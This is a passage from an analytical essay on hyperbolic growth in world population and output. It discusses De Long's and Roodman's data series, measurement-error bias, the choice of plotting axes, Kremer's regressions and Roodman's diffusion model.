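income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth (in % per year)

Multiplying by population then gives output. The growth rate therefore helps to set the level against which people plot it.

An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth adds about $117 to the income figure, a third of the $340. An error of that size in a single period moves the figure by only about a tenth, because De Long averaged growth over three neighboring periods before applying the rule. Between 10,000 BC and 1650, his incomes range from $331 to $556, a factor of 1.7, while population rises 136-fold, so the rule can't have produced the overall climb.

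Plotting output instead of population can change the order of neighboring points, however. Population rose from 265 million in 1000 to 360 million in 1200 and was still 360 million in 1300. De Long's output falls from $131 billion in 1000 to $119 billion in 1300, because his rule assigns a lower income per person when population stops growing. The point for 1300 is therefore to the right of the point for 1000 on a population plot but to the left of it on an output plot.

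De Long's formula also bends the plotted line, because it assumes, as Korotayev and Malkov's model does, that population grows in proportion to income above subsistence. This assumption lowers the exponent for output, as it does in their model. If population's growth rate is exactly proportional to its size (B = 1), the log-log slope for output is about 0.92 where population grows by 0.1% a year and 0.83 where it grows by 0.2%. AI Impacts found a B of 0.5 to 0.75 in De Long's output figures, and his formula may account for a little of the gap between that and 1. His early figures also can't be used to test Korotayev and Malkov's explanation, because he calculated them by assuming it.

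Roodman doubts that the relation holds so far back. De Long measured it over a period when the world was escaping Malthusian limits, then applied it to earlier periods when the world was still subject to them. The results also disagree with Maddison's later estimates, in which income fell slightly from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. In De Long's series, income rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, then barely changed. Newberry still prefers De Long's series, partly because the current Maddison data start in AD 1 and their regional figures don't add up cleanly to a world total. These are good practical reasons, but they don't make De Long's early income estimates more accurate.

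These figures come from the series that De Long labels "ex-Nordhaus". His preferred series adds an allowance for new kinds of goods, following an argument by the economist William Nordhaus. De Long reckoned that three quarters of world spending goes on things that didn't exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by four. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth from 1800 and nothing before. Output growth rises from 0.62% a year in 1750–1800 to 0.75% in 1800–1850 in the ex-Nordhaus series, but to 1.44% in the preferred series. De Long's adjustment therefore creates a regime shift around the industrial revolution in the preferred series. Roodman objects that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and he leaves the adjustment out.

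### Output numbers that follow population

Roodman used Maddison's income estimates where they exist, with some updates for Western Europe, and set income at $400 for 10,000 BC and earlier. For dates in between, up to 1500, he assumed the logarithm of income moved in proportion to the logarithm of population.

With $400 in 10,000 BC and Maddison's $467 in AD 1, this makes output grow about 1.04 times as fast as population throughout those ten thousand years. The early part of his output plot is a population plot with slightly stretched axes, so it isn't a second piece of evidence if it shows the same pattern as Kremer's plot.

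Roodman admits that the method may miss short-run Malthusian effects, such as those of the Black Death. Historians think European incomes rose after the plague because fewer people shared the same land. In Roodman's series, world population falls by 2.8% between 1300 and 1400 and income per person falls from $551 to $541, so output drops by about 4.5%. De Long's ex-Nordhaus output rises by 40% over the same century, because his income figure for 1300 reflects the deaths that were coming and his figure for 1400 reflects the quick recovery that followed. Both men started from the same population estimates, so the difference comes almost entirely from how they filled in income.

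### Why random errors tilt the plot downward

Suppose the population was 200 million at three dates a century apart, but a compiler mistakenly puts the middle figure at 180 million. Growth then seems to be −0.1% a year in the first century, starting from 200 million, and +0.1% a year in the second, starting from 180 million. The smaller population has the higher growth rate, so the line through the two points slopes downward, even though true growth was zero in both centuries. Overestimating the middle figure also produces a downward slope. If it is put at 220 million, growth seems to be +0.1% a year from 200 million and −0.1% a year from 220 million.

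Kremer noticed this and argued that it strengthens his result, because random errors make growth appear to fall with size, and he found that it rises.

Ecologists often plot growth against population size to look for density dependence, which usually means that growth slows as a population becomes more crowded. They have the opposite problem, because errors in the counts create the pattern they are looking for. Freckleton, Watkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Census error and the detection of density dependence*, explain that an error in one year's count reappears in the following change with the same size and the opposite sign. A population can then seem strongly density dependent when the real effect is weak or absent.

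Researchers took some time to settle how seriously measurement error affects tests for density dependence. In *Density Dependence in Time Series Observations of Natural Populations*, Dennis and Taper (1994) proposed a test that compares a model with density dependence against random growth or decline, and reported that it seemed robust to measurement error. But in *Sampling-variance effects on detecting density dependence from temporal trends in natural populations*, Shenk, White and Burnham (1998) concluded that this test and several others become invalid when the counts vary only through sampling error, and saw little justification for using them.

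A common remedy now is to model the errors explicitly. *Opposing effects of spatiotemporal variation in resources and temporal variation in climate*, a study of seabirds, treats each count as an imperfect measurement of the true population size and estimates that size and the errors together. Another approach is to estimate the slope that would appear if size had no effect. In *Dynamics of a goshawk population across half a century*, the slope for the real birds was −0.22. Simulated populations with exponential growth had an average slope of −0.11, so half of the observed slope would be expected even without an effect of size.

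For world population, the bias matters most between 200 BC and 1500, when the levels are close together, at 150 to 425 million. A 10% error in one figure changes growth over the next century by about 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as most of the growth rates in that period. We would therefore expect a shapeless cloud of points there even if growth was truly rising. Over the full range from 4 million to 5 billion people, a 10% error barely shifts a point along the horizontal axis, and the rise in growth rates that Kremer found remains clear.

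### Errors that do not average out

Kremer's argument depends on errors being independent from date to date and as likely to be high as low. Some departures from this are harmless. For example, if every figure is 20% too low, growth rates don't change, and on logarithmic axes the points shift left but their slope stays the same.

Rounding is a bigger problem because the size of the error depends on the population level. McEvedy and Jones rounded to the nearest 5 million above 100 million and to the nearest 25 million above a billion. Kremer's table shows 190 million people in both AD 200 and AD 400, which implies zero growth. Rounding alone could hide growth of up to 0.013% a year over that period, about half the rate in the next two centuries. Guinnane points out that such errors violate the textbook assumptions economists usually rely on when they dismiss measurement error.

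The more serious worry is that compilers chose figures to fit a theory of growth they already held. Kremer raised this himself and gave two replies. First, he says that as far as McEvedy and Jones reveal a theory, it isn't his. They describe population as rising after a great invention such as farming, then levelling off until the next one. Second, if they filled gaps by assuming constant exponential growth, that assumption favors the view he was arguing against.

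The second reply is right about gaps, but it doesn't cover the choice of 170 million for AD 1. McEvedy and Jones defend that figure mainly from their study of the Roman world, where they consider the case against higher numbers very strong. But they add that it fits better on "the sort of exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes" population growth. Guinnane quotes two demographers who call this dangerously circular. A low figure for AD 1 reduces calculated growth in the ten thousand years before it and raises it in the centuries after, which makes the first row of the AD 1 table accelerate. A preference for a smooth rise biases such figures in a particular direction, whereas random errors would push some up and others down.

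Kremer's first reply raises a different problem, because growth in bursts separated by pauses is close to the regime reading. McEvedy and Jones divide history into ancient, medieval and modern cycles, each of which they say can be seen as a burst of activity followed by a pause. They had evidence for some of the pauses, such as the decline of the Roman and Han empires. Where they had no evidence, their idea of how populations behave may well have shaped the numbers, so a staircase pattern in this series is weaker support for separate regimes than it looks.

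### Checks to run on any series

1. Trace each figure to the person who first produced it, and give imputed values a different symbol on the plot. Copies can also contain changes. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, reused Kremer's levels but moved the 1990 population to 2000 so that his model could run in steps of 25 years. That cuts growth after 1980 from 1.8% a year to 0.9%.

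2. Recalculate the growth rates and look for round doubling times, identical levels at successive dates and equal additions per period. These usually come from a rule.

3. Where two sources meet, take both ends of the growth rate from the same source. Kremer did this for 25,000 to 10,000 BC and got 0.0031% a year from Deevey's figures alone. The levels printed in his table, which switch source between those dates, would give 0.0012%. For 1900 to 1920, the same mistake would turn 0.83% into 0.55%.

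4. Find out whether growth or population went into the level. If it did, draw the population plot next to the output plot, and distrust any feature that appears only in the second.

5. Replace doubtful figures with rival estimates, one at a time, starting with AD 1. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes a table that sets several of them side by side.

6. Simulate a population that grows at a constant rate, read it off at the same dates as the real series, and add random errors about as large as HYDE's ranges. A few hundred repetitions show what slopes appear when size has no effect. One can also run the question backwards, as *Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea* suggests for shellfish counts, and ask how large the errors would have to be to produce the observed slope.

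## Turning estimates into points and choosing the axes

Each growth rate is calculated from population estimates at two dates, so the 38 population levels in Kremer's table give 37 points. The analyst still has to choose which level to plot against each growth rate and how to scale the axes. These choices can change the slope several-fold for the same data.

### From two estimates to one point

The average growth rate between two dates is

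growth rate = ln(end level / start level) / years

where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, Kremer lists 7 million people in 4000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC. The ratio is 2, ln(2) is 0.693, and dividing by 1,000 years gives 0.069% a year. A common mistake is to divide the total rise of 100% by 1,000 years, which gives 0.1%. This ignores compounding, and at 0.1% a year the population would have grown 2.7-fold.

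The formula assumes that growth compounds continuously. Annual compounding gives slightly higher rates (2.04% instead of 2.02% for the 1960s). But logarithms make it easier to merge intervals, because the growth rate over two neighboring intervals is the average of their rates, weighted by their lengths.

Kremer pairs each growth rate with the level at the start of its interval. These are seven of his points:

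| Interval | Start level (millions) | End level (millions) | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–300,000 BC | 0.125 | 1 | 0.0003% |
| 4000–3000 BC | 7 | 14 | 0.069% |
| 1000–1100 | 265 | 320 | 0.189% |
| 1300–1400 | 360 | 350 | −0.028% |
| 1800–1850 | 900 | 1,200 | 0.575% |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 3,693 | 2.02% |
| 1980–1990 | 4,450 | 5,333 | 1.81% |

The horizontal position comes from the second column and the height from the last. The end level affects only the height.

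### Why long intervals steepen the line

If growth speeds up during an interval, the average growth rate is higher than the rate at the start. For example, an economy with B = 1 that grows at 2% a year at level 1 reaches level 2 after 25 years, when it is growing at 4% a year. Its average growth rate over those years is ln(2)/25, or 2.77% a year, so plotting the average at level 1 puts the point 39% too high.

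The size of the error depends only on r, the ratio of the end level to the start level. When B is 1, the reciprocal of the level falls by s each year, so over T years it falls by s × T. Multiplying by the start level gives the growth rate at the start, which is (1 − 1/r)/T. The average growth rate is ln(r)/T. Dividing the average by the starting rate gives

overstatement = ln(r) / (1 − 1/r)

The factor by which growth is overstated is 1.09 for a rise of a fifth, 1.39 for a doubling and 2.14 for the 5.9-fold rise in world population between 1800 and 1990. For other values of B, the same formula works with r^B in place of r. If B is 0.5, the factor for a doubling is only 1.18.

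If r were the same for every interval, all the growth rates would be too high by the same factor. On logarithmic axes the points would move up by the same distance, and their slope would still be B. The slope changes when r increases with the level, as it must if growth is accelerating and the dates are evenly spaced.

Kremer's main fit, for example, has a slope of 0.524, so each extra billion people goes with 0.524 percentage points more growth. As a check, he fitted a line to evenly spaced dates only, with ten intervals of about 200 years from 200 BC and a last one from 1800 to 1990. The slope was 1.11, about twice as high. He explained that a longer period gives the growth rate more time to rise.

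The formula supports him. It puts the overstatement at a factor of no more than 1.27 in the ten earlier intervals but 2.14 in the last one, whose point is at the far right of the chart, where it has the most influence on the line. Dividing every growth rate by its overstatement lowers the slope from 1.11 to about 0.51. The same correction lowers the main slope only from 0.524 to 0.48, because the modern points in the full table are mostly ten years apart. The length of the intervals therefore accounts for nearly all the difference between the two fits. Without the 1800–1990 point, the evenly spaced sample has a slope of 0.50 even before correction.

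### Start, middle or end

One can also move the point to the right, to a level typical of the whole interval, instead of correcting the growth rate. When B is 1, average growth is exactly proportional to the average level over the interval. That average is unknown without data for the years in between, but the geometric mean of the start and end levels (the square root of their product) is a good substitute. For a doubling, the geometric mean is 1.41 times the start level, and the exact average is 1.39 times. For a 5.9-fold rise, the geometric mean is somewhat too high, at 2.43 times the start level instead of 2.14.

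The choice matters a great deal for the evenly spaced sample. The growth rates behind all four slopes in this table are the same:

| Level paired with the growth rate | Position of the 1800–1990 point (millions) | Slope (percentage points per billion people) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the interval | 900 | 1.11 |
| Average level if B is 1 | 1,926 | 0.51 |
| Geometric mean of start and end | 2,191 | 0.45 |
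| End of the interval | 5,333 | 0.17 |

The end level is a poor choice, since it understates the slope even more than the start level overstates it.

Using the geometric mean also cancels the tilt that random measurement errors would otherwise cause, provided both estimates are about equally uncertain. In the usual plot of growth against the starting level, errors tilt the points downward, because overestimating that level lowers the calculated growth rate. Plotting growth against the end level has the opposite effect, since an overestimate then raises both the level and the growth rate.

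Real booms and disasters can make growth and level move together even if size has no effect on growth. A century of good harvests, for example, raises both the growth rate and the end level, and so raises the geometric mean. The start level avoids this problem because the growth comes after it. The start level is therefore safer for a statistical test, as long as the intervals are short enough to keep the overstatement small, while the geometric mean is better for drawing the chart.

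### How short the intervals should be

The intervals in Kremer's full table shrink from 700,000 years to ten. From 1850 onward, population rises by less than a quarter within each interval, so the overstatement is at most 11%. It reaches about 240% for the eightfold rise between 1,000,000 and 300,000 BC.

Roodman measured how this affects estimates of B. He simulated many histories of world output with a true B of 0.552 and sampled them at dates spaced like those in the real series. He then applied Kremer's method, which uses the level at one date to explain average growth up to the next. The estimates were too high by only 0.019 on average, but their standard deviation across the simulated histories was 0.136. Roodman's own method, which models random shocks at every moment, reduced the standard deviation to 0.05. The small bias makes sense because the dates in the real series get closer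 together as growth speeds up, which keeps r from rising much with the level. With dates spaced this way, chance affects the estimate more than the interval problem does.

Shorter intervals also give noisier growth rates, because luck has less time to average out. Kremer found that the squared residuals in his fit, where a residual is the gap between an observed growth rate and the rate the fitted line gives at that level, were roughly proportional to one divided by the length of the interval. A ten-year point should therefore scatter about three times as widely as a hundred-year point. Kremer gave longer intervals more weight in some of his fits, and a chart can show this weighting with larger symbols.

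Annual data are also a problem because output fluctuates around its trend. Growth tends to be slow after an unusually good year, which makes high output seem to cause low growth. Roodman therefore prefers one observation per decade after 1950. When he used every year instead, his estimate of B for world output fell from 0.55 to 0.43.

Nielsen (2016), in *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained*, interpolated between the estimates and took the growth rate from the gradient at each date, instead of averaging over intervals. This gives the growth rate at a moment, which is what the hyperbolic equation describes. But the path between two estimates is a guess, and a smooth path makes any sudden change look gradual. Interpolation is therefore a bad method for deciding between one rising curve and separate growth regimes.

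Intervals of ten to 25 years are a sensible choice after 1850. For earlier dates, the gaps between independent estimates usually settle the matter.

### Linear axes

Kremer's opening chart has linear axes, with population from zero to 5 billion. On a chart 10 centimeters wide, the nine points from 1,000,000 BC to 1000 BC lie within the first millimeter. Of the 37 points, 27 are below one billion, in the left fifth of the chart. The other ten cover only the years from 1850 to 1990 but take up the remaining four fifths, so they dominate both the picture and an unweighted fitted line.

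The vertical axis has the same problem. If 2% growth is 10 centimeters high, the 0.069% growth of 4000 BC is about 3 millimeters high. The lowest possible growth rate in Yakovenko's pre-1700 equation, 0.036% a year, is less than 2 millimeters high. A line that passes through the origin and one that starts at that minimum look the same on this chart, although they imply different growth rates for small populations.

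Linear axes have two advantages. They can show zero and negative growth, and equal distances on them represent equal numbers of percentage points. For example, the fall in population growth from 2.02% in the 1960s to 1.81% in the 1980s is easy to see on a linear axis but is a very small step on a logarithmic one.

It helps to draw a second linear chart for the 24 intervals that begin before 1700. Its horizontal axis needs to reach only 600 million and its vertical axis only 0.25%, so the Black Death and the stagnation of the early seventeenth century stand out.

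### Logarithmic axes

With logarithmic scales on both axes, equal distances represent equal ratios. Kremer's population levels span more than four orders of magnitude and his positive growth rates almost four, so every era takes up a visible part of the chart. The slope is B whether the levels are in millions or billions.

The slope between two points is the logarithm of the ratio of growth rates divided by the logarithm of the ratio of levels. Between the year 1 and 1960, the population growth rate rose 36-fold and population rose 18-fold, so the slope is ln(36)/ln(18), or 1.24. Starting from a million years BC instead gives 0.87. Because the result depends on the starting date, two points chosen by hand are not enough to estimate B.

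The main drawback is that zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so four of the 37 points cannot appear:

| Interval | Growth rate per year | Kremer's comment |
|---|---|---|
| 200–400 | 0 | None |
| 1200–1300 | 0 | Mongol invasions |
| 1300–1400 | −0.028% | Black Death |
| 1600–1650 | 0 | Thirty Years' War, Ming collapse |

The four intervals that a logarithmic chart can't show cover 450 of the 1,450 years between AD 200 and 1650, and they are the periods that people who see plagues and collapses as noise have to explain. World population grew by an average of 0.073% a year over the whole period, but by 0.108% a year in the intervals that the chart can show. Leaving out the other four makes growth in the middle of the chart look about 50% faster than it was.

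Doubling times don't solve the problem, because a population that isn't growing never doubles. AI Impacts notes that its chart of world output, which uses doubling times, does not show brief periods of negative growth.

Merging intervals brings the missing years back. From 1200 to 1500, population rose from 360 to 425 million, or 0.055% a year, which can be plotted. But averaging over the whole period hides the Black Death. It is also better to choose a merging rule in advance and apply it to the whole series, because it is tempting to merge only the awkward intervals.

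The length of the intervals also affects which points go missing. In Roodman's series, world output fell by 0.7% between 2008 and 2009, so an annual chart with logarithmic axes would have a gap there. With one point per decade, growth from 2000 to 2010 is 3.8% a year and there is no gap.

It is usually better to keep the original intervals and draw the zero and negative points in a narrow strip below the main chart, at their correct horizontal positions. The strip can have its own linear scale. Alternatively, only the horizontal axis can be logarithmic. This semi-log chart can show every point and spreads the levels out evenly, although the earliest growth rates are still squeezed against zero. It is also the natural chart for checking the logarithmic rule, which appears on it as a straight line.

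### One misfit on both charts

The choice of axes can determine whether a rule seems to fit. The table compares three points with a line through the origin with Kremer's slope of 0.524 percentage points per billion people.

| Interval starting | Observed growth | Growth on the line | Difference (percentage points) | Observed ÷ line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 0.069% | 0.004% | +0.07 | 19 |
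| 1300 | −0.028% | 0.189% | −0.22 | Negative |
| 1980 | 1.81% | 2.33% | −0.52 | 0.78 |

On linear axes, the point for 4000 BC seems almost on the line, and the point for 1980 is the farthest from it of the three. On logarithmic axes, the point for 1980 is close to the line, the point for 4000 BC is more than a factor of ten above it, and the point for 1300 is missing.

The length of the interval explains only a little of the misfit at 4000 BC. Population doubled in that millennium, so if B is 1, the growth rate at the start would have been about 0.05%, which is still 14 times the rate on the line.

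Kremer defends the linear view on statistical grounds. He argues that early growth rates may be wrong by a large proportion, but they were so small that the errors in percentage points are small too, and those errors determine how precisely one can estimate the slope of a line. This is a good reason to trust his finding that the slope is above zero, but a weaker reason to think that one proportional rule covers all of history. If growth had followed the line, a population of 7 million would have taken almost 14,000 years to double, but in Kremer's table it took 1,000.

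The logarithmic chart is the fairer test of whether one rule holds across eras, because the rule is about proportions. The linear chart is more useful for judging how far recent growth has fallen below the line and what this means for a forecast.

### Plotting the reciprocal against time

One can also test the proportional rule by plotting 1/level against time, which doesn't require calculating growth rates. When B is 1, the plot is a falling straight line. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, used this plot to look for changes in the pattern. The line bends downward if growth speeds up beyond what the rule implies, bends upward if growth slows, and rises if population falls.

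This method has no interval problem, since each estimate is a point by itself, and periods without growth simply show up as flat stretches. The steepness of the line is s, the constant in the hyperbolic equation, so one can compare it directly with the slope of a linear growth-level plot. Here are the results for some of Kremer's figures:

| Period | 1/population at start (per billion) | 1/population at end (per billion) | Implied slope (percentage points per billion people) |
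|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 250 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 4000–3000 BC | 143 | 71 | 7.1 |
| 2000–1000 BC | 37 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 1–1000 | 5.88 | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| 1400–1600 | 2.86 | 1.83 | 0.51 |
| 1600–1700 | 1.83 | 1.64 | 0.20 |
| 1700–1800 | 1.64 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| 1800–1900 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1900–1990 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

If growth had followed one proportional rule throughout history, the last column would be constant. It is nearly constant from 1700 to 1990, although the last row averages faster growth in the middle of the twentieth century with slower growth afterward. Before AD 1, the values are much higher and vary by a factor of seven.

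Nielsen used other compilations of population estimates and fitted two separate straight lines to the reciprocal of population, one from 10,000 to 500 BC and another from AD 500 onward. The early line is 6.5 times as steep. On a growth-level plot, these would be two straight lines through the origin, and growth would drop from 0.25% a year on the first to 0.06% on the second while population rose. His fit therefore has separate periods, as in the regime reading, but growth depends on population size within each period. The early line is doubtful because, in Kremer's figures, the reciprocal falls much too unevenly before 500 BC for a single straight line to describe it well.

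Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, applied the same method to world and regional output and concluded that output naturally tended to grow hyperbolically. *The Postulate of the Three Regimes of Economic Growth Contradicted by Data* (2016) adds that a takeoff from stagnation should appear as a clear downward bend, and that if the line stays straight, the mechanism has not changed.

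Plotting the reciprocal of output squeezes large levels together, just as a linear axis squeezes small ones. In Roodman's series, 1/output is 12.8 per trillion dollars in AD 1, 0.36 in 1913 and 0.01 in 2019. On a chart that starts in AD 1, the 27-fold rise in output since 1913 takes up less than 3% of the height, so growth could have changed a great deal in that century without visibly bending the line.

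The reciprocal is also the right transformation only for B = 1. If B is 0.5, as Korotayev and Malkov proposed for output, one over the square root of the level declines linearly over time, and the plain reciprocal follows a curve. The method can check a value of B only after one has chosen it.

### A working set of charts

No single chart does everything, and drawing several from the same table takes little extra work.

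| Chart | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate against level, both axes logarithmic, with a strip for zero and negative growth | Comparing eras and reading B | Recent changes of a few tenths of a percentage point look tiny |
| Growth rate on a linear axis, level on a logarithmic axis | Keeping plagues and stagnations in view; checking the logarithmic rule | Early growth rates are all close to zero |
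| Both axes linear, whole series | Measuring the recent slowdown in percentage points | Everything before 1850 is in the left fifth |
| Both axes linear, intervals starting before 1700 | Seeing how large the early setbacks were | Errors in the estimates can be as large as the growth rates |
| 1/level against time | Checking whether B is 1 without calculating growth rates | Recent levels crowd together near zero |

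The logarithmic chart should come first because it is the only one of the four growth-level plots on which a given percentage gap between the data and the fitted curve looks equally large in every era. On all four, it helps to join the points in date order, because a population that shrinks moves back to the left and may pass through the same level twice.

It also helps to draw each growth rate as a horizontal bar from the start level to the end level, with a dot at the geometric mean. The bar for 1980–1990 runs from 4.5 to 5.3 billion, so the dot's position on it hardly matters. A bar for 1800–1990 would run from 0.9 to 5.3 billion, and readers could see that the dot's position was largely a matter of choice.

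## Fitting a line and knowing what it rules out

Fitting a line to a plot of growth rate against level gives an estimate of the slope with a margin of error. For world population and world output, the slope is far above zero, so the growth rate has not been constant throughout history. But a steep slope doesn't by itself favor one rising curve over separate growth regimes, because a line fitted to a series of upward steps in the growth rate would also slope upward.

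### Kremer's regression

Kremer fitted the equation

growth rate (% per year) = a + b × population (billions)

by least squares, which picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. His simple model implies that a is zero and b is positive. Under the null hypothesis, meaning the claim that the test tries to reject, b is zero and a is the constant growth rate.

| Sample | Points | Slope b (standard error) | Intercept a (standard error) | R-squared |
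|---|---|---|---|---|
| All intervals, equal weights | 37 | 0.524 (0.026) | −0.002 (0.036) | 0.92 |
| All intervals, weighted by length | 37 | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.0004 (0.0012) | 0.62 |
| After 200 BC, equal weights | 27 | 0.537 (0.033) | −0.032 (0.054) | 0.91 |
| After 200 BC, weighted by length | 27 | 0.548 (0.038) | −0.057 (0.025) | 0.79 |
| Evenly spaced dates | 11 | 1.11 (0.155) | −0.190 (0.060) | 0.85 |

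The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance puts into an estimate, and R-squared is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The first slope is 20 standard errors above zero, so constant growth is out. (The last slope is so high mainly because long intervals overstate growth.)

The intercepts are weaker evidence than they look. With equal weights, the intercept a could be anywhere between about −0.07 and +0.07, so that fit can't distinguish a line through the origin from one with a floor, such as Yakovenko's. Even 0.07% a year is as fast as population grew in 4000 BC. The weighted intercept is far more precise, but the two intervals between 1,000,000 and 25,000 BC cover 97% of the years and therefore get 97% of the weight. They show that a tiny population of foragers hardly grew, and provide very little evidence about farmers. In the last two rows the intercept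 is clearly below zero. The fourth line implies that any population under 104 million shrinks, but the world's population grew from 5 million to 100 million between 5000 and 500 BC.

The typical residual in the first fit is 0.17 percentage points, which is more than any growth rate in the table before AD 1000. Three intervals (the 1950s, 1960s and 1980s) account for about two thirds of the squared residuals. The R-squared of 0.92 therefore mostly reflects how well the line fits modern growth. It isn't directly comparable with the lower R-squared of 0.62, which has a different baseline because it refers to growth rates multiplied by the square root of the interval length. Measured against the weighted average growth rate, the line with the lower R-squared accounts for 84% of the variation.

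Other population series give slopes of 0.50 (Clark, 18 points), 0.52 (Deevey, 10 points) and 0.82 (Durand, only 5 points). Kremer also ran the regression by region and got 1.55 for Europe, 1.21 for China and 4.08 for India. These are compatible with a world slope of about 0.5 if growth everywhere depends on world population. A region with a fifth of the world's people should then have a slope about five times as high when its growth rate is plotted against its own population.

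He concedes that a function growing exponentially with the calendar year can, for some growth constants, displace population as a predictor in the regression. He replies that few obvious economic variables grew that way for so long, which is reasonable but relies on evidence from outside the plot.

### Letting the exponent vary

A straight line assumes that B is 1. Kremer relaxed this by fitting a constant plus K × population^B, with these results:

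| Weights | Estimates of B (standard error) |
|---|---|
| By interval length | 1.03 (0.08) with data to 1980; 1.22 (0.11) with data to 1960 |
| Equal | 0.91 (0.10) and 1.43 (0.12) |

For the equally weighted fits, the printed table gives a B of 1.43 for the data that run to 1980 and 0.91 for the data that stop in 1960. These two values appear to be swapped. With the constants printed beside it, a B of 1.43 implies growth of about 3.75% a year in the 1980s, when the true figure was 1.8%. The lower value makes sense for the data that run to 1980, because the slowdown after 1970 flattens the curve and reduces B.

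Two of the 37 intervals can move B by half a point. Kremer says to treat the estimates with caution because quite different exponents fit almost equally well. All four estimates of B are far above zero, but together they narrow it only to around 1, perhaps more.

### Looking for a break

If separate regimes produced the slope, one might expect the line to change at the industrial revolution. Kremer checked for this with a Chow test, which fits separate lines to the data before and after a chosen date and tests whether they fit better than a single line by more than chance would explain.

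The test finds no break at 1800 with the full sample, but it can find one if the sample stops in 1960. In Kremer's data, the population growth rate rises by 0.36 percentage points per extra billion people before 1800, and by 0.77 from 1800 to the 1960s. Adding the 1970s and 1980s cuts the later slope to 0.46, close to the single line's slope of 0.52. Because the recent slowdown hides the earlier speed-up, the full-sample result is poor evidence that nothing changed in 1800. Kremer accepts that research may have become more productive around then.

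He also tested for breaks at two other dates. The weighted fit shows little evidence of a break at 1970 and none at 200 BC, while the unweighted fit suggests breaks at both dates, with a higher intercept before 200 BC. He also used CUSUM tests, which add up the errors from predicting each point with a line fitted to the earlier points. If the sum drifts too far from zero, the relationship has probably changed. The sum doesn't drift that far in the weighted fit.

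Another check is to lengthen the sample one interval at a time. Without weighting, and using ordinary critical values, the slope becomes significant by 4000 BC, then loses and regains significance several times until 1650. With weighting, it is significant at every date after 4000 BC. Kremer argues that the ordinary critical values are too strict. Under constant growth, a series that wanders at random tends to give a slope that is too low, so even a modest positive slope is unusual. With the Dickey-Fuller critical values he prefers, the slope on population stays significant throughout.

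None of these tests checks whether the growth rate was constant on each side of a break. The Chow test compares one sloping line with two sloping lines, not with flat lines at different levels.

### Why Roodman objects to least squares

Kremer's regression has a separate random error for each interval, and that error has no further effect within the interval. Roodman objects that in a hyperbolic process a shock changes the level, which changes the growth rate, which then magnifies the shock.

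In the earlier example, B is 1 and growth is 2% at level 1. Without shocks, the level reaches 5 after 40 years. If an early shock raises the starting level to 1.1, the level reaches 9.2 instead, and if a shock lowers the starting level to 0.9, it reaches 3.2. A 10% shock at the start therefore raises the final level by 83% or lowers it by 36%. The distribution of outcomes is skewed, with a long upper tail, and the skew grows as the interval lengthens. Least squares can't represent this skew. Kremer's use of it is also inconsistent, because he applies the same equation to intervals of every length. If errors like those in his model occur every five years, growth over ten years doesn't follow the ten-year version of his equation.

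Roodman's alternative is a diffusion model, which lets chance act at every moment:

1. Over a tiny step of time, the expected growth rate is s × level^B + δ. The new term δ is a constant rate of growth or decay that applies at any level.
2. A random shock then moves the growth rate up or down. Its typical size is proportional to level^(B/2), so when B is positive a larger economy gets larger percentage shocks.
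3. The new level determines expected growth in the next step, so the effects of each shock carry forward.
4. Replacing the level with x = level^(−B) turns this into an equation that the mathematician William Feller studied in 1951 and that people now use in finance. Output is infinite when x reaches zero.
5. The solution gives the probability of every possible level at the next date, given the present level and the number of years in between. Roodman picks the values of s, B, δ and the shock size that make the recorded levels as probable as possible.

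Unevenly spaced dates cause no trouble, because step 5 works for a gap of any number of years. The weak point is step 2. Roodman chose that form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how large a role chance has played in economic history.

### What the diffusion model estimates

The paper dates from June 2020, although it appeared on arXiv only in May 2026, and its data end in 2019. Roodman fitted the model to four versions of his GWP series:

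| Start of series | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | Every year | 0.52 (0.03) |
| 1,000,000 BC | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) |
| 10,000 BC | Every year | 0.43 (0.04) |
| 10,000 BC | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) |

He mildly prefers the last version, partly because it leaves out the time before humans had language. The gap between 0.43 and 0.63 is four or five times the standard errors, so the choice of sample adds more uncertainty than chance does. Every estimate is well above zero and well below 1.

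Errors in the old data matter less. Roodman lowered all the levels by his measure of their uncertainty, which cut the oldest by almost two thirds, and B fell from 0.55 to 0.49. Raising the levels by the same factors raised B to 0.62. Switching to De Long's output figures, with both series ending in 2000, lowered B from 0.60 to 0.52.

For population since 10,000 BC, Roodman's B is about half of Kremer's 1.03. Their methods differ, and so do their samples. Roodman's sample includes the fall in birth rates up to 2019 and leaves out the foragers before 10,000 BC. Income per person gives a B of 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, but these fits are bad. Half of the histories simulated from them reach infinity by 6600 BC.

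To test for constant growth, Roodman refitted the model without the term s × level^B, so that expected growth is δ at every level. On the series starting a million years BC, the data are so much less probable under this version than under the full model that the p-value rounds to zero. Kremer's regression rejected constant growth just as decisively.

The model does less well on checks of its own assumptions. If it were right, each observation would have a 10% chance of landing in each tenth of the distribution predicted from the previous one, and a high position at one date would not help predict the position at the next. With yearly data after 1950, the fits fail both checks. With one observation per decade, they pass the first, perhaps only because so few points remain, but still fail the second. High positions follow one another in the nineteenth century and low ones after 1960. This pattern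 contradicts the model's assumption that the current level holds all the relevant information about what comes next.

Roodman also notes that most observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BC. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because he fitted the model to this one history, and a history near the median at one date will usually still be near it at the next.

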